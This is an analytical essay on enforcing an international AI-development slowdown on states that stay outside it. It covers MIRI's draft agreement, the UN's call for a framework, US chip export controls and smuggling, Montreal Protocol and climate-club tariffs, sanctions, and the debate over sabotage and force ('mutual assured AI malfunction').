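In its draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the founders to do much of the expensive early monitoring, which would make joining cheaper for small countries later. This makes sense as a way to help countries that cannot afford inspectors, but it also gives countries that can afford them a reason to wait. The founders could avoid this by basing the discount on a country's income rather than on when it joins, as the Montreal Protocol did with its aid for developing countries.

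The founders could also promise to give every existing member any better terms they later offer a newcomer. Trade agreements have used such most-favored-nation clauses for centuries. With 50 existing members, offering one latecomer an extra $1 billion a year might then cost $51 billion a year, so the founders could credibly refuse. But they might also be unable to make a special offer to the one country they needed.

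If limits were based on how much compute each country already has, countries could rush to buy chips before the deadline. The NPT avoided a similar rush by recognizing as nuclear powers only countries that had tested a device before January 1967, a year and a half before the treaty opened for signature. Negotiators could likewise base AI allowances on chips installed a year before the talks began. India and the Gulf states would like this less than the United States would, because their largest data centers are still mostly in planning.

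### The UN's call for a framework

Most governments have had no part in designing any of these bargains. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

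He did not propose a slowdown. In September, after Amodei's essay, he had warned that voluntary pauses that were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His warning supports checking compliance and including more countries, both of which a slowdown would need. The day after the Barbados summit, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

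Guterres also argued that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A voice in decisions is what the two designs offer least. The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic amount of computing power.

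Regional pools of chips could suit a slowdown well. A few large shared sites would be easier to inspect than dozens of national ones, and if one country tried to misuse the chips, its neighbors could stop it. The founders could offer to supply the chips in return for inspections. But participants in Barbados asked for the chips as a matter of fairness, and some would resent having to accept limits on AI to get them.

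Negotiating a treaty in a year would be fast but possible. Governments negotiated the UN's climate convention in about fifteen months, between February 1991 and May 1992, partly by leaving out binding emissions cuts, which they argued about for the next five years. An AI framework written that quickly would probably leave out limits on development too, but it could settle how to test a model and which incidents to report. The US and China could then use those rules in their own agreement, instead of asking other countries to accept tests they had no part in writing.

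## Trade restrictions and sanctions against states that stay outside

A country that turns down every reward for joining an agreement may still join if staying out would hurt it enough. The members could tax its exports, cut it off from their banks or refuse to sell it chips. Withholding chips could help even if the country never joined, because it would develop AI more slowly with fewer of them. Companies would also have less reason to move to a place where they could not buy hardware or sell to members.

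The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes most of these measures. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that companies there could not undercut members by skipping safety work. They would also deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment, and could add sanctions and visa bans. To keep their companies and researchers from moving, members would ban them from funding, teaching or otherwise helping prohibited research anywhere in the world. Former AI developers would get paid positions in safer research, which would make them more expensive for outside countries to hire.

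The United States has already tried a rule like this. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

### Who can withhold chips

The supply chain for AI chips lets a few governments withhold them. China has substitutes for most steps in the chain, but Epoch AI finds that they are much weaker or only just starting production.

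| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Huawei, whose best 2026 chip is about half as fast as an H100 |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, with about half as many transistors in the same area |
| Printing the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Probably none until after 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, which is only beginning to expand production |

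The United States can restrict some of these steps even when foreign companies perform them. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC therefore needs an American license to make certain chips for Chinese customers, even though it makes them in Taiwan.

### Four years of American controls

US controls introduced in October 2022 required licenses to sell China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, then designed another, the H20, when Washington tightened the limits a year later. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when Washington restricted those too. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then limited H20 imports itself. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million units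 of high-bandwidth memory before restrictions on it took effect in December 2024.

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, replaced its near-automatic refusal of such sales with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that American customers would still have enough chips and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips being exported. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

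By May 2026 BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). If all had arrived, they would probably have supplied more computing power than smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. But their status in the records was "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Beijing was meanwhile encouraging companies to buy Chinese hardware (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026)). American chips might therefore be a weaker reward for China than many Americans assume.

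Washington's latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets Chinese companies that use chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license to supply any data center, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American.

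The rule counts computing power as "significant" above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H100s. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, that many chips would take 38 days to reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule applies according to where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting chips in Brazil. The members of a slowdown could write a similar rule for companies that moved away, but it would have to apply according to where a company used to be based.

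### What the controls achieved

According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, export controls and Nvidia's better chips have given the United States about ten times as much compute as China, and that advantage has given it the lead in models. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Some of this gap would exist without the controls, because American companies also spend far more. But if a tenfold advantage in compute produces a lead of only months, denying a country chips will slow its AI development but not stop it.

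China's own production of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Memory is the main obstacle. Only about 240,000 of those chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the stockpile of foreign memory should run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

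Those percentages are reassuring if the aim is to keep America ahead, but less so if it is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Huawei's chips from 2026 alone could in theory complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over three days.

Smuggling adds to this supply. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, based partly on court cases and news reports that account for nearly 300,000 of them. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but thinks the true share could be from 10 to 80%. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips.

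The controls make chips more expensive. In one case, Chinese buyers paid about $230 million for hardware worth $180 million, and in another they paid $103 million for hardware worth $50 million. A laboratory that pays double can buy only half as many chips on the same budget, so for companies with good connections the ban works more like a heavy tax.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying restricted chips through published government contracts. The amounts were small, but the buyers apparently had little fear of being caught, since their purchases were on public record.

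On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centers, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors.

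Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the missing processors reached China, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 26 days. The case suggests that a seller's inspections can show that chips are missing but not where they went.

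In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators complain about smuggling, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also objects that Chinese developers remotely use advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This was generally legal until the November rule.

### If China enforced the controls too

The United States now tries to keep chips out of China, whose government has no wish to help. Reselling smuggled chips is not a crime in China, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising them online. If China joined a slowdown, it could outlaw this trade and question the sellers. Chinese customs officers recorded the server imports from Malaysia that do not match Malaysia's export figures, so they may already know who many of the importers are.

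If China joined, smugglers would also lose their largest customers, and countries that the United States had cut off would lose the only serious alternative supplier, because Huawei could no longer sell them chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

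Countries outside the agreement would keep the chips they had. The MIRI team expects those to wear out and become obsolete, but obsolescence would do little to hold these countries back during a freeze, because a country trying to reach a frozen frontier does not need newer, better chips. Suppose 10% of its chips fail each year, while better algorithms let each remaining chip do 1.5 times as much useful work as the year before. After five years it would have 59% of its chips, but they could do more than four times as much work as the original stock did. This is another reason to combine chip denial with limits on research.

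### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFC-11 and other ozone-destroying chemicals, is the best-known case of countries using trade restrictions to bring others into an agreement. Two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. It initially required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments moved the deadline for a complete ban up to 1996 and gave developing countries more time.

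The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol worried that factories would move to countries that had not signed, so they banned members from importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. In 1993 members also stopped importing non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it followed the rules anyway.

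A non-member could still make CFCs for its own use, but it had fewer places to buy or sell them as more countries joined. South Korea, which exported large numbers of cars and appliances, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade rules. Members rarely had to punish anyone, since the threat was usually enough.

The threat did not persuade China and India to join. Both argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the solution. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of replacing CFCs in developing countries. It started with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. In 2009 the protocol became one of the first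 two treaties that every member of the United Nations had ratified.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade ban, because companies also found cheap substitutes for CFCs. Makers of spray cans switched to gases such as butane, and some electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell the replacements. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, or more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone.

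A country that gives up frontier AI has no equally good replacement for it. It could keep using existing models, which would be enough for many hospitals and factories, but not for a government that wanted a military advantage. The leading country would also lose its lead by acting alone, whereas the United States gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did.

A ban on trade in AI products would also be harder to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design it. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any. They also considered banning those goods, but decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible.

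### A club with a tariff

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, asked in *Climate Clubs* (2015) whether trade penalties could persuade countries to cut their carbon emissions. He imagined a club whose members all charge at least an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not need to match the carbon emitted in making each product.

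Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if that leaves it better off. He then tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs from 0 to 10%. In one example, the price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Its annual gain or loss would be:

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
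| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion |
| 4% tariff | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out and benefiting from the other countries' cuts. With a 4% tariff, it gains $44.1 billion by joining, much of it from charging the tariff to the countries still outside. Most sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, but a modest tariff can benefit a large importer by forcing foreign sellers to lower their prices.

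In Nordhaus's tests of a climate club, no region joined without a tariff on non-members. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions was much more expensive while the penalty was the same.

This last result matters most for AI. Suppose a country exports $400 billion of goods a year, and following the agreement would cost it $10 billion a year in lost AI income. If its exporters pay the whole tariff and keep selling as much as before, joining costs less than staying outside once the tariff rate times its exports to members exceeds $10 billion a year.

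| Share of exports going to members | Tariff needed if joining costs $10 billion | Tariff needed if joining costs $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 11% |

The United States and China buy about a quarter of the world's imports, so the first row shows roughly what they could do alone. Each new member would make the same tariff do more harm to countries still outside. In practice, exporters would sell less as the tariff rose, and the tariff could never cost a country more than its trade with members was worth. If its leaders expected AI to be worth more than that, no tariff would persuade them to join. Tariffs would therefore work best on countries that expect modest gains from AI, which are also the least worrying.

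Nordhaus warned that his model did not cover a catastrophe that strikes once emissions pass some threshold. The danger from superintelligence is more like such a catastrophe, because a club that brought in 14 of 15 regions could still fail if the last one built superintelligence.

### How often sanctions work

Sanctions can go much further than a tariff by stopping trade in certain goods, freezing assets or cutting off banks. The standard study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, 2007 edition), examined 204 uses of sanctions since the First World War and judged 34% at least partly successful. The success rate was about half when the goal was a modest change in policy, but about 30% when it was to weaken a country's military or force some other major change. Sanctions also worked more often against friendly countries than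 against enemies.

They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target had done what the sanctioning country wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. The political scientist Robert Pape objected that this gave sanctions too much credit. In 1997 he reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. In eight the target had not really given in, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear.

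Elliott replied that Pape had judged sanctions by whether they work alone, while governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Both can be right, because Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force and Elliott was asking whether they help. Pape's figure is more relevant to members of a slowdown who hope to avoid force.

Both counts may miss some of the best results, because a country that gives in to a threat never faces the sanctions. Suppose members threaten 100 countries, 40 give in at once, and 20 of the other 60 give in after sanctions begin. The sanctions would have worked in a third of the cases where members imposed them, but the policy as a whole would have worked in 60%. The countries that resisted the threat would also be the most stubborn, which is why stronger sanctions can look less successful.

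The MIRI Technical Governance Team points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a country that seeks a forbidden technology, but neither example is encouraging. The United Nations first imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea has tested five more weapons since. Sanctions helped cut Iran's oil exports by more than half between 2011 and 2013, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. But the United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Sanctions keep working only if the country under them believes that complying will end them.

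### Why the largest countries are hardest to punish

A large country can retaliate against trade restrictions. Nordhaus assumed that the club's treaty would forbid retaliation, but a country that had refused to sign the treaty would have no reason to obey it. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The following month China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Within about three weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China could also restrict rare earth exports to a coalition that tried to force it into a slowdown.

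Trade law is a smaller obstacle. Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally has to charge all other members the same tariff on a given product, so a penalty tariff on all of one country's goods would break the rule. Nordhaus wanted to change the law openly rather than stretch an existing exception, and warned of the danger to the trading system. Governments could claim the national security exception instead. The WTO has had no working appeals court since 2019, so a country that objected would probably retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

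Sanctions also cannot take back technology a country already has. An import ban might stop a foreign company from selling its AI services in member countries, but it would not stop that company from downloading an open-weight model and improving it at home. To prevent that, members would have to keep dangerous models from becoming public.

The longest-running dispute is whether denying a country chips pushes it to make its own. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers that have to use Huawei's chips also help it find and fix software problems. Huang says Chinese developers already have plenty of compute, and that American companies should be allowed to compete for their business. Transformer replies that Huang cannot say this and also claim they buy Nvidia's chips because those are better.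 McGuire argues for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot catch up.

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, and created a national investment fund for it in 2014. The controls have probably made this effort more urgent, but they have also denied China the machines and memory it most needs. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory production grows very quickly, Huawei's output in 2030 will be only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. That would still equal the compute of 12 to 18 million H100s in one year, several times all the compute China has now. Denying China chips may therefore help for the rest of this decade, but it could not by itself support a halt lasting decades.

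The American controls also give China no reason to join a slowdown, because the US government has not said it would lift them if China joined. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set out how any country could escape its trade ban. Many members of Congress would oppose offering to lift the controls in return for China joining. When discussing chips going to China at the December hearing, Scott said the door "must be slammed shut".

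## Sabotage and military force against states that stay outside

Trade restrictions can slow a country that rejects an agreement, but they cannot stop one that already has enough chips and is determined to use them. The remaining option is to disable its AI project by sabotage or, as a last resort, by military force. Two groups of researchers openly defend disabling such projects. One would write it into a treaty, and the other expects rival governments to do it with or without one.

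### What the MIRI draft allows

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, "Protective Actions", would let a member act on credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, it could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military means.

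Each member would decide for itself when to attack, but would have to publish a statement naming its targets, its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards, and could call for sanctions if it found the attack unnecessary or disproportionate. Since the council would at first consist of the United States and China, each would help judge its own attacks.

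Most arms control treaties have no provision for attacking violators. Scher and colleagues include one because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can also limit what governments do. They also suggest ways to reduce the need for force against former members. For example, the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips.

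### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that governments will sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government would fear for its survival if a rival came close to superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. The threatened government would therefore disable the project first, and if every government expected this, none would dare to bid for dominance. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

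Their ladder of escalation begins with spying. It then moves to secret sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and physical attacks on the same targets, though they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The highest steps are threats against targets unrelated to AI, and wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain these steps to each other, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They also want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

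| | MIRI draft agreement | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A treaty | Each government's fear for its survival |
| Reason to attack | Work towards superintelligence | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| Who decides | Any member, with a review afterwards | Any government able to attack |
| Intended result | A halt that could last decades | A standoff until governments can verify something better |

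Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would ban. MAIM would restrain China even if it refused to sign anything, but it would restrain the United States just as much. It would also slow AI much less than a treaty would, because companies could keep improving their models until a rival government felt threatened.

### Could anyone tell in time?

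An attacker would have to identify a dangerous project before it succeeded. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that American and Chinese spies probably could not do this reliably. They can watch chips and data centers but could miss a better algorithm. A Chinese stockpile of chips could be meant for a secret project or a national cloud service. Spying also reveals techniques that help the spy's own country catch up, so the target has good reason to resist it.

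Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that 2 in every 100 large projects are dangerous, and that an agency flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. For every 100 projects, it would flag an average of 1.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the attacks based on its warnings would hit harmless projects.

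Western intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's weapons programs. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a much larger nuclear weapons program than the agencies had suspected. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that the country turned out not to have.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor intelligence makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They consider fully automated AI research the clearest reason to attack. They say that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that vague warnings can work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly what would count, and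 no rival has tested the threat. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, while outsiders might not see a change in how a laboratory does its research.

The MIRI draft's procedure could also be too slow. A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. With 2 million H100-equivalents, it could by then have finished a training run a hundred times over the limit. The draft lets members skip the usual steps in an emergency, but that is when they would have the least evidence.

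### Would a nuclear-armed state believe the threat?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over research that looked harmless, because both have nuclear weapons. But they say leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Experts differ widely on how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette of RAND and his colleagues among those who think it least likely.

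In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China could test a weapon, and tried to interest the Soviet Union in joint action. The Soviets did not take up the idea, and in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month. Washington held back even though China had no nuclear weapons at the time. Since China now has hundreds, Beijing has little reason to expect an attack.

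The threat of sabotage might fail to deter even a government that believed it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a government would lose its project whether it gave the project up or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues fear that both sides would watch each other so anxiously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

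Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival that kept going would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research and reveal its intentions. They think MAIM would be useful even if it gained only a few years. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that nuclear deterrence relies on the certainty of retaliation against a known attacker, while a government might never learn who had sabotaged its training run. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by stopping projects in advance, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker.

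*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models why the threat of retaliation has kept nuclear powers cautious. A first strike makes sense only if success is worth at least (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *I* is the attacker's loss from the attack itself, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, success must be worth 120 when *π* is one-half, but 1,000 when *π* is one-tenth. The model assumes that the loser of an AI race could not retaliate, so waiting is no longer safe. That assumption would hold only if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, which Matt Sheehan's nuclear specialists and Mazarr both doubt.

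The threat of force is least credible against China, the most important possible holdout, which has nuclear weapons. India has them too. The threat would be more credible against a country without nuclear weapons, but members would have less need to attack it, because Washington could order American companies to switch off the chips they own there.

Some critics would instead make attacks pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect and disperse their data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and seeks to avoid disrupting American progress. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States commit itself not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They admit that this promise would be hard to believe, because a later president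 or a much more powerful America could break it. These proposals might make war less likely, but none would slow AI. Better-protected data centers would also weaken the threats that MAIM and the MIRI draft depend on.

### What happened in Iraq and Iran

Governments have sabotaged or bombed several nuclear programs, and historians still argue about the results. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would make plutonium for bombs. Defenders of the strike say it stopped Iraq from getting a bomb through plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Critics say French engineers and international inspectors would probably have noticed any misuse of the reactor.

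The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapon before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and that the strike prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a determined effort in secret. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, and the program grew to employ thousands of people. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. Not every attack has prompted such an effort. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

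Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly created, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials estimated that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program by up to two years, but some outside analysts saw little effect because Iran's total production of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet also infected about 100,000 computers worldwide, which shows that even careful sabotage can spread beyond its target.

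The 2015 agreement with Iran probably delayed a bomb more than Stuxnet did. Before the agreement, Iran needed two or three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Under the agreement's limits, it would have needed about a year, with inspectors in place to detect the attempt. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran installed better centrifuges and enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. By early 2025, it could have produced enough for a bomb in a week or two.

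Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. President Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The strikes destroyed a great deal of equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

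Force would work best alongside chip controls, against a country that could not make its own chips. Iran could build its own centrifuges, but few countries can build AI chips. If a country outside the agreement had 100,000 H100-equivalents and lost 90% of them, it would need 290 days instead of 29 to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the coalition controlled the chip supply, the country might never replace the lost chips. China, however, could replace 90,000 H100-equivalents in five or six weeks at Huawei's expected rate of production this year.

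An attack cannot destroy an algorithm, and a project can keep copies of its models in many places. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect sabotage to work as a deterrent only temporarily, because better chips and algorithms will let smaller projects do dangerous work. A government that expected attacks would also have a reason to hide its chips, as Iraq hid its uranium program.

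### The law on using force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The two main exceptions are self-defense and action authorized by the Security Council. Article 51 permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also use force when an attack is clearly about to happen, but few would extend this to a danger that might appear months or years later.

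Training an AI model is not an armed attack. General international law also doesn't limit what weapons a state may develop; the International Court of Justice said in 1986 that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that self-defense against superintelligence may have to come early because the danger is so large and could develop so fast. Most governments would have to accept a much broader idea of self-defense before their view became law.

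The treaty could not change the law for states that refused to sign it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations take priority over its obligations under other treaties. Members could promise each other not to describe an attack on a non-member as aggression, but the non-member would keep its right to defend itself.

The UN Security Council could authorize force against a threat to peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. China could veto any resolution against itself, whether or not it joined the agreement. If it did join, the council could authorize force against a smaller holdout, provided that Russia, Britain, France and the United States did not veto the resolution.

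In practice, powerful states often avoid punishment. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak but imposed no sanctions. In 2025 Israel and the United States claimed self-defense. Many lawyers rejected this claim, but the American veto protected both countries from council action.

Sabotage, like bombing, can violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of law and cyberattacks by a group of international lawyers, concluded that Stuxnet was a use of force. The Charter also bans threats of force, so MAIM's open threats of physical attack would be a legal problem even if nobody carried them out.

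Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and that threatening to disrupt it is self-defense. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. But if governments accepted the self-defense argument, China could use it too. American companies' data centers would be the first lawful targets, because those companies are the closest to superintelligence.

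### Could a safety agreement start a war?

The moral objection is that enforcing an agreement meant to protect people could kill some of them. An attack on a data center could kill its staff and cut off hospitals that rely on it, and the country under attack might strike back. A government could also use AI as a pretext for war. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by banning conquest and requiring attackers to publish their reasons, but the attacker would still be the first to judge whether an attack was justified.

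Its drafters answer that force would be a last resort and that the threat of it should make attacks rare. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would be even worse than a nuclear war, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team believes, ruling out force could also lead to deaths.

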